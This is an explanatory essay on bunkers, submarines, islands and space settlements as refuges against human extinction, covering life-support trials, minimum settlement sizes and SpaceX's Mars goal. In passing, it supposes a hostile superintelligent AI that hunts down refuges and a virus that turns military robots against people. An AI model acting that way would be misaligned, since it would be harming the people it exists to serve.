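# Robot-built refuges and space settlements as insurance against human extinction

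## What is a refuge, and why would humanity want one?

A refuge is a place that people prepare so that its occupants can outlive a global catastrophe and rebuild afterwards. Proposals range from bunkers and remote islands to habitats under the sea and towns on the Moon or Mars. Most are meant for the rare disaster that would otherwise leave nobody alive. Ordinary civil defence instead aims to save as many people as possible from disasters that many others will survive anyway.

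A global catastrophe does severe harm worldwide but need not end humanity. An existential catastrophe kills all humans or permanently destroys humanity's prospects. To prevent an existential catastrophe, a refuge must preserve those prospects as well as keep people alive. If a few thousand survivors could never get beyond subsistence farming, humanity would avoid extinction but still lose nearly everything it might have become.

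The 2025 review *Extinction of the human species* divides the proposed causes of extinction into external threats, such as an asteroid impact, and human-made ones, such as war or a catastrophic physics accident. All of them would require events that have been very improbable in the past or are unprecedented. Researchers therefore can't calculate the odds from historical records and rely heavily on judgement to estimate them.

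Writers also call refuges "bunkers" or "shelters", and the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, lists all three terms as synonyms. The philosopher Nick Beckstead's *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (2015) uses a stricter definition: a refuge is a place designed both to be especially likely to survive and to aid the recovery. A cellar that keeps a family safe from fallout for two weeks meets only the first condition.

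A space settlement is a place off Earth where people live permanently and raise children. The International Space Station has had people aboard continuously since 2000, but it is a base rather than a settlement because its crews rotate and go home. A settlement is self-sufficient if it can continue indefinitely without deliveries from outside. This requires replacing its own worn-out machines, which is hard. A greenhouse town with plenty of food and sunlight is not self-sufficient if nobody there can make a new water pump.

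In *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (2015), Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra propose surface independence, or complete isolation from Earth's surface, as the "gold standard" for a refuge. Such a refuge could be underground, under water or in space. Isolation protects the occupants from the catastrophe and from desperate or hostile survivors outside. However, a sealed refuge must make or store all its food, and an underground one must get rid of its waste heat or its occupants will slowly overheat. Islands offer partial isolation because the sea separates them from the mainland, but ships and aircraft can still reach them (Alexey Turchin and Brian Patrick Green, *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, 2019).

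### Surviving, lasting and rebuilding

People ask three different things of refuges, and a place can do one of them well and fail at the others.

The most modest purpose of a refuge is to keep some people alive while the catastrophe runs its course. This may not require a bunker. Seth Baum and the geographer Vanessa Adams studied China and Western Australia in the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic and concluded that both had worked as refuges, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022). The case is good evidence that a large, ordinary territory, even one that isn't remote, can hold off a disease for a time. It is much weaker evidence that such a refuge could prevent extinction, because the outside world kept working and trading throughout.

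Some catastrophes would leave the outside uninhabitable for longer than any stockpile lasts, and a settlement on another planet might never get help again. The occupants would then have to survive for generations, so they need enough founders to have healthy grandchildren and a way to repair everything that keeps them alive. Baum and colleagues add that people should live in the refuge all the time, because nobody can predict when disaster will strike, and that it should be pleasant enough that they want to. Some of the other qualities they list conflict, since a refuge should be secret enough to keep outsiders away yet accessible to people who are not already inside.

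Rebuilding is the third task, and survival does not guarantee it. In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007), the economist Robin Hanson assumed, as a reference point, that humanity survives if one hundred people remain reasonably close together and dies out within a few generations if fewer do. In a healthy enough environment, the hundred could live as hunter-gatherers and slowly work their way back to farming. If they then grew at the pace of earlier farming societies, they would regain today's population and productivity within twenty thousand years. This thought experiment uses a round number for convenience and assumes that the land outside is fit to live on. Survivors on Mars would also have to build or keep a ship that could take them to Earth before they could rebuild there.

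### The insurance argument

The case for refuges rests on humanity's dependence on one planet. Engineers would call Earth a single point of failure, because no one lives elsewhere to carry on if it fails. A second population, living out of reach of a disaster that killed the first, would survive. Extinction would then require two failures instead of one, making it less likely.

A little probability makes the argument more exact. Let E be a disaster that kills everyone outside the refuge, and let F be the failure of the refuge. Then, for disasters of this kind,

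P(extinction) = P(E) × P(F given E).

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1% chance in a century of a catastrophe that kills everyone on Earth. If a refuge has a 20% chance of failing whatever happens on Earth, it reduces the chance of human extinction from 1% to 0.2%. Now suppose that a second refuge has the same safety record until the catastrophe but relies on spare parts from Earth. If it has a 95% chance of failing once those supplies stop, the chance of extinction is 0.95%, which is hardly any improvement.

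So the argument requires the two populations to be independent at every step. The second has to be out of reach of whatever destroys the first, but a war can spread to both, and a traveller can carry a germ from one to the other. The second population also has to manage without the first's goods and knowledge. Engineers call a single fault or event that disables both the original and its backup a common-cause failure, and distance alone does not rule it out. A refuge with an even chance of surviving, then of lasting, then of rebuilding would avert the existential catastrophe in one case out of eight, because the chances multiply.

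Why take trouble over so remote a possibility? Hanson's answer has two parts. One concerns how disasters are distributed. For many types of disaster, the chance of an event with severity S above some level s seems to follow a power law,

P(S > s) = k·s^(−α),

where k is a constant and α measures how quickly large events become rare. When α is below 1, most of the expected deaths come from the very largest events. For deaths in war Hanson used a published estimate of 0.41, and on that curve wars that kill at least ten times as many people are only about 2.6 times rarer. The far end of the curve is extrapolation, as Hanson accepts, because no event in the data killed most of humanity. Physics also cuts the curve short for some hazards. Beckstead observes that rock breaks before an earthquake can get much stronger than magnitude 9.6.

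The case for refuges also depends on how much worse extinction would be than a disaster with survivors. A disaster that killed 99% of today's eight billion people would leave some 80 million alive, and their descendants could recover. One that killed everyone would also prevent every later generation. Anyone who counts only the deaths will see little difference between the two, so the case rests on the moral premise that the existence of future generations matters a great deal. Beckstead accepts that refuges look expensive per life saved but might look cheap per future generation allowed to exist.

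A refuge helps only if a disaster leaves the number of survivors close to the minimum humanity needs to recover. Hanson argues that the likelihood of this depends on how much people differ in their ability to withstand a disaster. If they differ little, an event slightly stronger than one that kills most people will kill everyone, and prevention is the only hope. If they differ a lot, some disasters will leave a population just above or below the minimum, and a well-stocked refuge could determine whether humanity recovers. Building refuges deliberately increases those differences.

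In 2014, the philosopher Karim Jebari used ideas from safety engineering to make a similar proposal. Engineers add barriers and physical separation to a system because these protect against many kinds of failure, including kinds that nobody foresaw. Jebari suggested that isolated, always occupied underground refuges could be such a barrier for humanity. People could build them without knowing which catastrophe to expect. But Beckstead, who quotes Jebari, went through the proposed catastrophes one by one and found few in which a refuge would plausibly make the difference.

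### From *Pale Blue Dot* to a share prospectus

The idea predates this research and began with space. Louis Halle argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 1980 that colonies beyond Earth would keep humanity safe in a nuclear war. The astronomer Carl Sagan brought the argument to a much wider audience in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). He reasoned that impacts from space threaten every planetary society in the long run, so any civilisation that lasts must learn to travel between worlds. In 2001 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the *Daily Telegraph* that colonies in space might be humanity's only hope.

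Hanson and Jason Matheny turned from space to refuges on Earth. In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), Matheny suggested that these might be more cost-effective than refuges in space. Governments already had elaborate bunkers for their leaders, and there were plans for remote vaults to protect crop seeds, but Matheny knew of no self-sufficient, remote and permanently occupied refuge meant to protect humanity as a whole. Citing Hanson's figure of a hundred residents, Matheny conceded that so few people would need thousands of years to repopulate the planet, but called this a small setback compared with extinction. Baum and colleagues later tried to combine the two approaches. They proposed offsetting the high cost of a space refuge by attaching it to missions that would fly anyway for scientific, political or commercial reasons.

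Elon Musk has gone furthest with the commercial route. He founded the rocket company SpaceX in 2002, and its stated mission includes making life "multiplanetary". SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus of 3 June for its first public sale of shares, says that life on a single planet exposes humanity to threats that are unpredictable and uncontrollable on a planetary scale, and that moving beyond Earth would provide "species-level redundancy". It adds, "We do not want humans to have the same fate as dinosaurs." Eight days later the company set the price at $135 a share, in a sale worth about $75 billion (*Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering*, 2026). The previous record was the $26 billion raised by the oil company Saudi Aramco (Condon, *We do not want humans to have the same fate as dinosaurs*,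 2026).

The prospectus also shows that SpaceX has tied Musk's pay to the goal. In January 2026 the board granted him one billion restricted shares in 15 nearly equal portions. Each portion has its own target for the company's market value, starting at $500 billion and rising by $500 billion at a time to $7.5 trillion. No portion vests until SpaceX has also established a permanent human colony on Mars with at least one million inhabitants, and Musk must still work for the company at that point. Some press accounts, including *Elon Musk's proposed pay package in SpaceX's IPO filing* (Roytburg, 2026), reported that the whole award depended on reaching $7.5 trillion, but the prospectus sets a separate target for each portion. At the $1.75 trillion valuation that Roytburg said the market expected, SpaceX would already have passed the first three targets, and the colony would be the only remaining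 target for those shares.

The award is good evidence that the company takes the goal seriously enough to write it into a contract, although Musk benefits even if nobody ever reaches Mars, because he can vote the shares in the meantime. It is poor evidence that the goal is achievable, and Roytburg puts the timetable anywhere from several decades to never. The colony condition, as the prospectus describes it, requires a set number of permanent residents but not self-sufficiency. A city of a million people that depended on cargo from Earth would therefore release Musk's shares without insuring anyone against the loss of Earth.

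### What AI and robots changed

Small groups have always been the weak point of the insurance argument, and Hanson's account of how societies grow explains why. People in larger societies can specialise more narrowly, and some goods and services cannot exist below a certain scale. A modern economy constantly relies on separate systems for electricity, water, medicine, transport and much else, and a long failure in one can bring down the rest. A hundred people cannot master all those trades, so Hanson's survivors start again as hunter-gatherers. AI and robots might supply the labour and skill that such a group lacks. In the Mars colony Roytburg describes, robots would build the habitats, grow the food and produce the fuel, and the AI directing them would have to run on Mars because signals from Earth arrive too late. SpaceX bought Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026 and tells investors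 that AI speeds up its mission, but Roytburg wrote in May that none of the technology for such a colony existed yet. If machines can do this work, a few thousand people might keep an industrial society running where earlier writers assumed they would need millions. But robots wear out, and a colony that needs chips and motors from Earth to maintain them is as dependent as one that needs engineers.

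## How well could bunkers, islands and ocean habitats work?

Most designs for refuges on Earth adapt government bunkers, naval submarines that make their own oxygen and fresh water, or remote islands like those where people have lived for centuries. The hardest part is sustaining people for long enough, because existing bunkers hold months of food and some catastrophes could make the surface dangerous for decades.

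### Underground shelters

Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, describes an underground shelter for about 150 people aged 18 to 40, in a remote old mine, cave or disused bunker. A lottery like the one for American jury service would pick most of them for about a year each. They would spend some weeks in quarantine before going in. A small staff of engineers, doctors, psychologists and growers would live alongside them. The shelter must always be occupied, because anyone who arrived after an outbreak began could bring in a germ with a long incubation period.

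Jebari wants the shelter to last at least a few decades. Storing enough calories is manageable, since 150 people eating a bare 600 grams of dry rice a day would need just under 1,000 tonnes over thirty years. But nobody stays healthy on rice alone, and stored food ages, so the residents would also raise fish and grow plants in nutrient solution under lamps. That takes a lot of electricity, which Jebari would get from a small nuclear reactor such as Toshiba's 4S, which was designed to run for 30 years without refuelling but was never built.

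The reactor would probably be the most expensive item, so Jebari estimates the shelter's cost from that of an American Ohio-class missile submarine, which has a reactor, carries a crew of 155 and costs $2 billion. Even at ten times that price, the shelter would cost far less than the $700 billion that Jebari extrapolates for 80 people on the Moon. The comparison is rough and leaves out decades of running costs.

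Food and heat are closely linked in a sealed shelter. Baum and colleagues point out that making food chemically takes less energy than growing it, though people may not enjoy eating it. *Power-to-food* (García Martínez, Lazouski and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 ways of turning carbon dioxide into food. Making synthetic fats and growing bacteria on hydrogen each converted more than 10% of the energy supplied into food, while synthetic carbohydrates still cost too much to compete. A diet of 2,100 kilocalories a day contains about 2.4 kilowatt-hours. At 10% efficiency, producing it would take a constant supply of about 1 kilowatt per person, or 150 kilowatts for Jebari's shelter. If crops under lamps were 1% efficient, the shelter would need 1.5 megawatts.

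Nearly all of that power ends up as heat. Rock gets about 25°C hotter with each kilometre of depth, so a very deep shelter has no cool rock around it to absorb that heat. Baum and colleagues suggest laying networks of pipes, or building near running groundwater or inside ice.

### Submarines and seabed habitats

The sea solves the heat problem. Turchin and Green, in *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe*, proposed in 2017 to convert retired Ohio-class submarines, which sit in water that averages about 6°C and are hard for desperate survivors to find or board. Without its 24 missiles of 59 tonnes each, such a submarine could carry 1,416 tonnes of supplies. At 5 kilograms per person per day, these would last

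1,416,000 kg ÷ (155 people × 5 kg) ≈ 1,827 days,

or five years. Halving the ration would stretch them to ten, but the vessel itself would probably not last that long. Turchin and Green put the limit without a port overhaul at about five years, because seawater corrodes the hull, marine life grows on it and equipment breaks down. The longest time underwater that they could find on record was about three months.

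They also suggest a much cheaper step, which is to put more women, seeds, tools and practical books aboard submarines that already go on patrol. Their preliminary estimates cover a wide range:

| Option | People | Time independent of the surface | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military submarines with an added refuge role | about 1,000 | 4 months | $1–100 million |
| One old submarine rebuilt as a refuge | 100–300 | 6 months | about $1 billion |
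| One new, purpose-built submarine | 200–500 | 2 years or more | $2 billion |
| One giant "ark" | 2,000–5,000 | 10–100 years | $20 billion |
| Ten purpose-built submarines | 2,000–5,000 | 2 years or more | $100 billion |
| Ten submarines, each with a port island | 2,000–5,000 | 50 years | $200 billion |

These are order-of-magnitude guesses. Elsewhere in the same paper, the ark costs up to $100 billion. The figure of six months for a rebuilt submarine is also hard to reconcile with five years of supplies.

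Fixed habitats on the seabed are further from independence. The German engineer Rüdiger Koch spent 120 days in a capsule about 11 metres underwater off the coast of Panama, coming up in January 2025. Food and visitors reached him through a tube with a staircase, which led down from a structure above the water. Vanguard, a habitat for four divers that the British company DEEP unveiled in Florida later that year, gets its air and power from a buoy on the surface. Both show that people can live underwater for a while, but the stay would end if the supply boats stopped coming or the buoy was wrecked.

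### Islands

An island offers little protection from a blast or a giant wave, but it may feed people for generations. Turchin and Green compared 15 islands in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* and favoured Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean. It has no airport, and the return voyage from Réunion takes 28 days. About 45 people live at its scientific station on the main island, which has fresh water, sheltered harbours and 3,000 sheep. Kerguelen has no large trees for building ships, so survivors who lost theirs might never be able to leave.

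In *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* (2021), Boyd and Wilson found Australia, New Zealand and Iceland the most promising refuges from worst-case biological threats. Unlike a hidden base, these countries already have farms, hospitals, universities and governments that can close a border. Turchin and Green think New Zealand alone might maintain mid-twentieth-century technology, without advanced computers, and repopulate the world in several centuries. Quarantine also has some historical support, since New Caledonia and American Samoa had no deaths from the 1918 influenza.

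An island that is good for one disaster may be poor for another. New Zealand has volcanoes, and Kerguelen would suffer in an ice age. Jehn and colleagues (2026) describe their review, *No Place to Hide?*, as the first to examine which locations are more resilient to nuclear war, asteroid impacts and large eruptions. Turchin and Green suggest combining the designs, with a submarine for the violent phase, a bunker for shelter and an island for the long recovery. They give no price for an island refuge but expect that storing seeds, books and data on the best islands would improve the odds cheaply.

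### How long have people lived in sealed habitats?

A bunker or submarine that has to last for decades needs closed life support, a system that recycles air, water and nutrients so that little or nothing must be added. The International Space Station recycles water and some oxygen, but it still depends on rockets to bring food and other supplies every few months. The longest trials of more complete systems took place on the ground.

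In 1972, Soviet scientists in Krasnoyarsk, Siberia, finished BIOS-3, a sealed steel habitat of 315 cubic metres for up to three people. The crew grew wheat and vegetables under xenon lamps, and tanks of algae helped to renew the air. The longest run, with a crew of three, lasted 180 days. The system recycled nearly all the air and most of the water, but the crew ate dried meat from outside and dried and stored most of their bodily waste. Over decades, storing the waste would remove nutrients from the farm.

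Biosphere 2 was far more ambitious. In September 1991 eight people entered a sealed glass-and-steel complex in Arizona and stayed for two years. It covered 1.27 hectares and contained a farm, a small rainforest and a miniature ocean. Over the first 16 months, oxygen fell from 20.9% of the air to about 14.5%, roughly like living at an altitude of 4,000 metres, and the managers had to pump more in. Microbes in the rich soil used up oxygen and gave off carbon dioxide. Plants would normally have turned that carbon dioxide back into oxygen, but the bare concrete absorbed much of it first.

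The farm grew more than 80% of the food in the first year, but the crew still had too little to eat and lost a lot of weight. Jebari notes reports of depression, factions and communication failures among them, and thinks hunger and thin air probably made morale worse. A second crew entered in March 1994 and left after six months amid a dispute over the project's management.

The oxygen loss matters most for anyone planning a refuge because it was slow. At the average rate of loss, oxygen would have been at about 18.5% at the end of a six-month trial, a level few people would notice. A fault that takes ten years to become dangerous could go undetected in every test run so far.

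Lunar Palace 1, at Beihang University in Beijing, has come closest to full recycling. Eight students, living there in alternating groups of four, occupied it for 370 days in 2017 and 2018. They grew grain and vegetables, raised mealworms for protein and recycled about 98% of the material they used. A refuge could cover the other 2% from stored supplies. If each person uses 15 kilograms of air, food and water a day, the shortfall is 0.3 kilograms a day, or about 3.3 tonnes per person over thirty years.

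So the biology looks manageable for a year, and stored supplies could cover small losses for much longer. The machines are a bigger worry, because all three habitats took their electricity from outside and their operators could buy a new pump or lamp whenever one failed. None of the trials lasted long enough to show whether a closed community could replace its own equipment.

### Beckstead's filter

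Even a refuge that works perfectly would help only in some disasters. Beckstead describes building one as a bet that a global catastrophe will happen, that the people inside will survive it, and that they will then be able to help civilisation recover when nobody outside could do so without them. He sets aside how likely each proposed catastrophe is and asks which ones could meet the second and third conditions.

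Many catastrophes would do too much damage for a refuge to help. A hostile superintelligent AI or an alien invader could find and destroy the refuge, and runaway self-copying nanomachines or a physics accident that consumed the planet would leave nothing to hide in. Earthquakes and hurricanes, by contrast, would leave too many survivors for a refuge to matter. Beckstead also rules out severe climate change, supernovae and gamma-ray bursts, arguing that the damage to the environment would outlast any stay in a shelter.

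That leaves disasters in which a small group in a refuge might be the only survivors of a period of intense destruction. Beckstead finds only two candidates. One is a pandemic engineered to kill everyone, though the attacker would also have to reach more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples, perhaps by spraying germs from aircraft. The other is a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon that would spread long-lived radioactive cobalt-60. There is no public record of anyone building one, and according to a 1950 analysis, the fallout probably could not spread evenly enough to kill everyone.

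Fallout from a cobalt bomb could also outlast a refuge's supplies. Cobalt-60 has a half-life of 5.26 years, so about 88% of its radioactivity would remain after a year in a typical private shelter, and about 52% would remain when the converted submarine ran out of food.

Many of the deaths from a nuclear war, a large asteroid or a supervolcano would come from hunger, because soot or dust in the upper atmosphere would block sunlight. A refuge's food stores would add almost nothing to the world's grain stocks, livestock and fisheries. But they might be safe from looters, and from pressure to share food so evenly that nobody has enough. Beckstead doubts that this requires a refuge, since an armed group that seized a grain elevator could achieve the same thing.

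In a social collapse, more than one person in 10,000 would probably survive, which today means at least 800,000 people. A few hundred people in a refuge would make up a tiny share of the survivors and their useful skills, but they might be the only group with food, tools, skills and a working organisation in one place. Beckstead considers isolation and coordination the most promising benefits of refuges.

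Existing shelters provide some of this protection. Swiss communal bunkers have room for the entire population and food for four and a half months, and private companies sell places in shelters stocked for a year or more. Beckstead therefore guessed that ordinary work on biosecurity and nuclear security, or on ways to produce food without sunlight, would do more good than building refuges. Open Philanthropy accepted this conclusion in *Improving Disaster Shelters to Increase the Chances of Recovery* (2014). It thought shelters seemed fairly likely to help only against engineered pandemics, and that there were better ways to deal with those too.

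### The replies

Baum and colleagues were much more hopeful in a study published in the same volume of the journal *Futures*. They thought isolated refuges could keep some people alive through many of the proposed catastrophes. Baum and Adams later studied refuges during COVID-19, but their work does not settle the dispute, because the world outside the refuges they studied survived too.

Turchin and Green reply to Beckstead with an argument about how often disasters of each size occur. In their example, asteroids about 10 kilometres across are 30 times rarer than those of 1 kilometre, and those of 100 kilometres are 30 times rarer again. If refuges can save humanity only from the middle size, they matter in about 3% of these impacts, while impacts too large for any refuge make up only 0.1%. So an asteroid big enough to threaten extinction will usually be one that a well-placed refuge could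 survive.

This is a good reply for natural hazards, which become much rarer as they get larger. Turchin and Green put the chance of a large impact in the next century below 0.01%. The reply is weaker for deliberate attacks, because someone who designs a pandemic to kill everyone is aiming for the extreme end. Turchin and Green accept that the pattern does not hold for every type of catastrophe.

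They add several disasters to Beckstead's list. A submarine might wait out a brief period of extreme heat. If a computer virus turned military robots against people, it might also hide until the robots ran out of power. They also think new technology will make engineered pandemics and radioactive contamination more likely than Beckstead assumed. Even so, they estimate only about a 1% to 10% chance that submarines would save humanity in such an event.

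Their best point may be that an island or submarine crew could preserve useful skills by continuing to teach its children. Scattered survivors of a collapse would find it easier to loot old factories than to learn to run them, so those skills could otherwise die out even if many people lived. Beckstead had already allowed for this kind of benefit, so the two sides are closer than the argument about asteroids suggests. They still disagree about whether a purpose-built refuge would preserve skills better than the farmers, survivalists and remote towns that would probably survive anyway.

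### Filtered shelters for an engineered pandemic

Recent work focuses on the one risk that Open Philanthropy singled out. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, examines three severe biological threats to the United States. The worst for shelters is an airborne germ that multiplies and persists in the environment, so avoiding infected people is not enough. One hypothetical example is mirror bacteria, which immune systems might fail to recognise because they would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life.

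The RAND report proposes rooms with filtered air kept at slightly higher pressure than the air outside, so that any leak blows outwards. These could be in highly engineered buildings or retrofitted ordinary houses. People would still have to go out to keep essential services running, so the report adds up the germs they would breathe in indoors and during trips in protective gear. It assumes that the government acts quickly and the public cooperates, so the results test the equipment rather than forecast what would happen. The report recommends building and testing prototypes.

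The cheapest version is little more than a plastic bubble with a series of high-grade air filters. *Last Line of Defense*, a 2024 proposal for shelters against mirror bacteria, estimates that the materials would cost less than $10,000 per person for each year of protection if manufacturers made them at scale. A place in Turchin and Green's rebuilt submarine would cost $3 million to $10 million. The bubble is so much cheaper because it cannot withstand a blast and its occupants need outside supplies of food, power and new filters.

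Water is another weak point. *A mirror bio shelter might cost as little as USD10,000* recommends drawing it from old aquifers, which surface water can take more than a century to reach. The shelter's proposers do not expect people to stay in the bubbles until the danger passes, because the germs might never go away.

Masks may be a better first purchase than sealed rooms. *The four pillars*, a plan for countering catastrophic pandemics, argues that the lungs are the body's weakest point because they have a large surface and people cannot stop breathing. For germs that spread from person to person, Patel and colleagues recommend stockpiling reusable respirators for essential workers and cleaning the air in their workplaces. If these measures kept society running, few people would need a sealed room.

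### What automation would change

Machines could ease some of these limits. Software can monitor every valve and sensor in a habitat day and night, but monitoring alone would not have solved Biosphere 2's oxygen loss, because the staff could already see the oxygen falling and needed to work out where it was going. An AI system that could trace such a fault using only computers inside the refuge would partly make up for the lack of outside experts.

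Automatic controls can also do harm. Jebari suggests locking the doors temporarily when a signal, such as a dramatic fall in world share prices, points to a global catastrophe. An ordinary financial crash could then lock 150 people inside.

Robots could do much of the planting, harvesting and cleaning, but they would not reduce the light that crops need. They would save more by reducing the number of people to feed. With a crew of 20 instead of 155, the submarine's five-year store would last nearly 39 years. The hull would then limit how long the submarine could operate. Turchin and Green hope that repair drones and metal 3D printers could extend the hull's life, although these machines would also need spare parts. A crew of 20 may be enough to run a refuge but too few to repopulate the Earth.

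### Can anyone test a refuge before it is needed?

A common worry about bunkers is that they would not be properly tested until the catastrophe itself. Jebari's yearly rotation would partly address this, because each group would live under the real conditions and the staff could learn which rules prevent quarrels and which equipment breaks. Submarine crews already do something similar for three months at a time. Neither the bunker groups nor the submarine crews face the hardest part, which is knowing that their families may be dead and that no replacement crew or spare parts will come.

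A few years without failure are weak evidence that a refuge will last for decades. Suppose a refuge has the same chance of a fatal breakdown every year. After n years without one, we can be 95% confident only that the yearly failure rate is below about 3/n. A refuge with at least a 90% chance of lasting thirty years must have a rate below about 0.0035, and showing this with the same confidence would take about 850 years without a fatal breakdown. Ten identical refuges would need about 85 years each, but this calculation ignores the fact that real machines fail more often as they age.

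Engineers can shorten this by testing pumps, reactors and filters separately, and by stopping deliveries to a working refuge for several years to see what fails. Turchin and Green suggest trying to make a community on Devon Island in the Canadian Arctic self-sustaining, since anyone who fails there will certainly fail on Mars.

Inhabited islands are the only refuges that have supported people for centuries. Easter Island supported several thousand people for more than a thousand years, with no reactor or air filters to maintain. Even a long record doesn't guarantee survival. An earlier population on Pitcairn died out, although the present community has lasted about 200 years.

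## How many people does an independent settlement need, and can robots replace some of them?

Published estimates of the smallest workable settlement range from 22 people, with regular food shipments from Earth, to more than a million, with no outside help. They differ largely because they are based on different requirements. A settlement needs enough unrelated parents to have healthy descendants, enough working hours to keep everyone alive, and enough specialists to make and repair the things it depends on. Whichever of these requires the most people determines the settlement's minimum population.

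### Inbreeding and drift

A minimum viable population is the smallest starting group with a good chance of lasting for many generations. In a closed group, it depends partly on inbreeding. Most people carry some faulty gene variants that do no harm because a second, working copy of the gene makes up for them. Related parents are more likely to both pass on the same faulty variant, leaving their child without a working copy.

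Geneticists measure this with the inbreeding coefficient F, the chance that a child's two copies of a gene come from the same ancestor. Marin (2017), in *HERITAGE*, calculates it by adding up a term for each ancestor that the parents share:

F = Σ (1/2)^(P + M + 1)

P and M are the numbers of generations from the father and the mother back to that ancestor. First cousins share two grandparents, each two generations back, so their child has F = 2 × (1/2)^5, or 6.25%. According to Marin, harm starts to show when F is above 5%, and children are noticeably weaker when it is above 10%.

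Avoiding cousins only delays the problem. Each generation inherits a random sample of its parents' gene variants, and in a small group some variants disappear by chance. This is called genetic drift, and it eventually makes everyone in the group related. Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, gives the standard formula for how much inbreeding builds up over G generations:

F = 1 − (1 − 1/(2Nₑ))^G

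The effective population, Nₑ, is roughly the number of people who contribute equally to the next generation. It is usually well below the headcount because some adults have no children and others have many. With an effective population of 50, inbreeding would reach 33% after 40 generations, or about a thousand years. With 400, it would reach 4.9%, and keeping it below 1% would require about 1,990. Turyshev offers such limits as illustrations and concludes that no single founding number applies to every settlement, because the number needed depends on who the founders are and who has children with whom.

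### Why the genetic estimates differ

The best-known estimates come from studies of starships that would take centuries to arrive. Their passengers, like the survivors in a refuge, could not expect any newcomers.

In 2003, the anthropologist John Moore proposed a crew of 150 to 180 for a 200-year voyage, using a program written to simulate marriages, births and deaths in small bands of prehistoric migrants. The crew would start as young, childless couples and have children late, which spaces out the generations. Moore also expected the voyagers to return to Earth, where their descendants could marry into a large population. When Marin simulated this plan, the crew shrank to about a third of its original size in 200 years, and about a fifth of those left showed some inbreeding.

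Cameron Smith, also an anthropologist, estimated in 2014 that a crew of 14,000 to 44,000 was needed. Smith wanted about 10,000 people of breeding age to reach the destination, because natural populations of humans and other vertebrates are often about that size. The crew also had to be large enough to withstand a disaster on the way. In Smith's simulations, about 2,000 people could maintain their numbers for some centuries, so a large part of the estimate is a margin for genetic diversity and disasters.

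*Computing the Minimal Crew* (Marin and Beluffi, 2018) gives the lowest of the three estimates, a crew of 98. Their program simulates each crew member's life during a 6,300-year voyage, with births, accidents and deaths determined partly at random. When they first tried a fixed rule of about two children per woman, a crew of 150 died out after about a tenth of the journey, and even a crew of 14,000 died out by about year 1300 of the voyage.

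They then made the rule on births depend on the number of people aboard. When a ship built for 500 held fewer than 450, women had three children on average. Above that, nobody could start a pregnancy. Parents had to be between 32 and 40, and related people could not have children together. About half the voyages succeeded with 50 founders, 94% to 98% with 68, and all of them with 98.

A hundred successful simulations show only that the failure rate is probably below 3%. The simulated plague killed 30% of the crew, but it struck in year 2500, when the ship was already full. The program left out mutation, natural selection and drift, so Marin and Beluffi call 98 people a lower limit. The crew would also have to obey strict rules about childbearing for more than 6,000 years, and Turyshev argues that no settlement should compel people to reproduce.

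Smith and Marin later worked together on a compromise in *World ships* (Hein, Smith and colleagues, 2020), which suggests villages of about 1,000 people, several of which could travel together but separate during an epidemic. The early farming villages they looked at had a similar average size, about 1,100 people. For planning, 1,000 is a more useful figure than 98 because it leaves room for accidents and for people to choose their own partners. Frozen sperm, eggs or embryos could add genetic parents without adding passengers, but robots can't reduce the number a population needs.

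### The Mars study that found 22

News reports in 2023 gave a much smaller number. *An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling* (Arguello, Hammer and colleagues, 2023) simulated individual settlers with different skills and personalities and concluded that a colony needs at least 22. But the simulated colony depended on Earth, which sent food every 78 weeks, and four new settlers might arrive with a shipment. A colony counted as stable if it kept at least 10 people for 28 years, or soon returned to 10 after falling below that.

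The researchers ran the model only five times. Starting groups of 22, 30 and 34 passed, but groups of 26 and 38 failed. More settlers should not make a colony less stable, so chance probably explains much of the pattern. Settlers with the "agreeable" personality type survived best, which may be some evidence of how a small crew copes with stress, but that result follows largely from the high coping scores the researchers gave them.

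Anamaria Berea, one of the researchers, doubts that any settlement could manage in full isolation. In Universe Today's *What's the Bare Minimum Number of People for a Mars Habitat?*, Berea said that isolated villages and countries have not thrived and that even Antarctic bases get regular supplies. Berea also thinks that anyone who can send people to Mars once could keep sending supplies. That is reasonable for an ordinary colony, but a refuge has to keep working if supplies from Earth stop. Some remote islands supported people for centuries with little outside help, although their inhabitants already had breathable air.

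### Counting the hours of work

*Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* (Salotti, 2020) examines whether an isolated group on Mars would have enough time to do everything it needs to survive. In its scenario, the settlers live under a dome and grow food in glass greenhouses with iron frames. They make solar cells, simple vehicles, clothes and spacesuits, but they have no computers, robots or electric grow lights.

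The model lists 31 activities. For each one, Salotti estimates the hours r that a lone settler would need in a Martian year, which lasts 16,487 hours. Larger groups save time because they share equipment and specialise, so the model divides r by a sharing factor nᵃ, where n is the number of settlers. The group can survive if

Σ rᵢ / n^(aᵢ) < hours available per person.

Sharing saves no time when a is 0, and when a is 1 the whole group can do the job in the time one person would need to do it just for themselves. An oxygen plant has an a of 0.7, so if 100 people share one, each spends about a twenty-fifth of the time they would need alone. Health care has an a of only 0.1, since one nurse can't treat everybody at once.

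Take metal production, for which r is 5,640 hours and a is 0.6. With 110 settlers, the time per person is

5,640 / 110^0.6 = 5,640 / 16.8 ≈ 336 hours.

That adds up to about 37,000 hours for the whole settlement, or 11 people working 1,800 hours per Earth year. But the inputs are rough guesses. Salotti puts the uncertainty at ±3,800 hours for r and ±0.15 for a. Metal production would take each settler 54 hours at the favourable ends of both ranges and 1,139 hours at the unfavourable ends.

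The same calculation for all the activities gives these totals:

| Type of work | Hours for a lone settler | Hours per person with 110 settlers |
|---|---|---|
| Air, water and food | 6,770 | 773 |
| Energy | 6,960 | 415 |
| Industry | 30,122 | 1,795 |
| Building | 6,020 | 605 |
| Children, health care and social life | 8,820 | 3,192 |
| Total | 58,692 | 6,780 |

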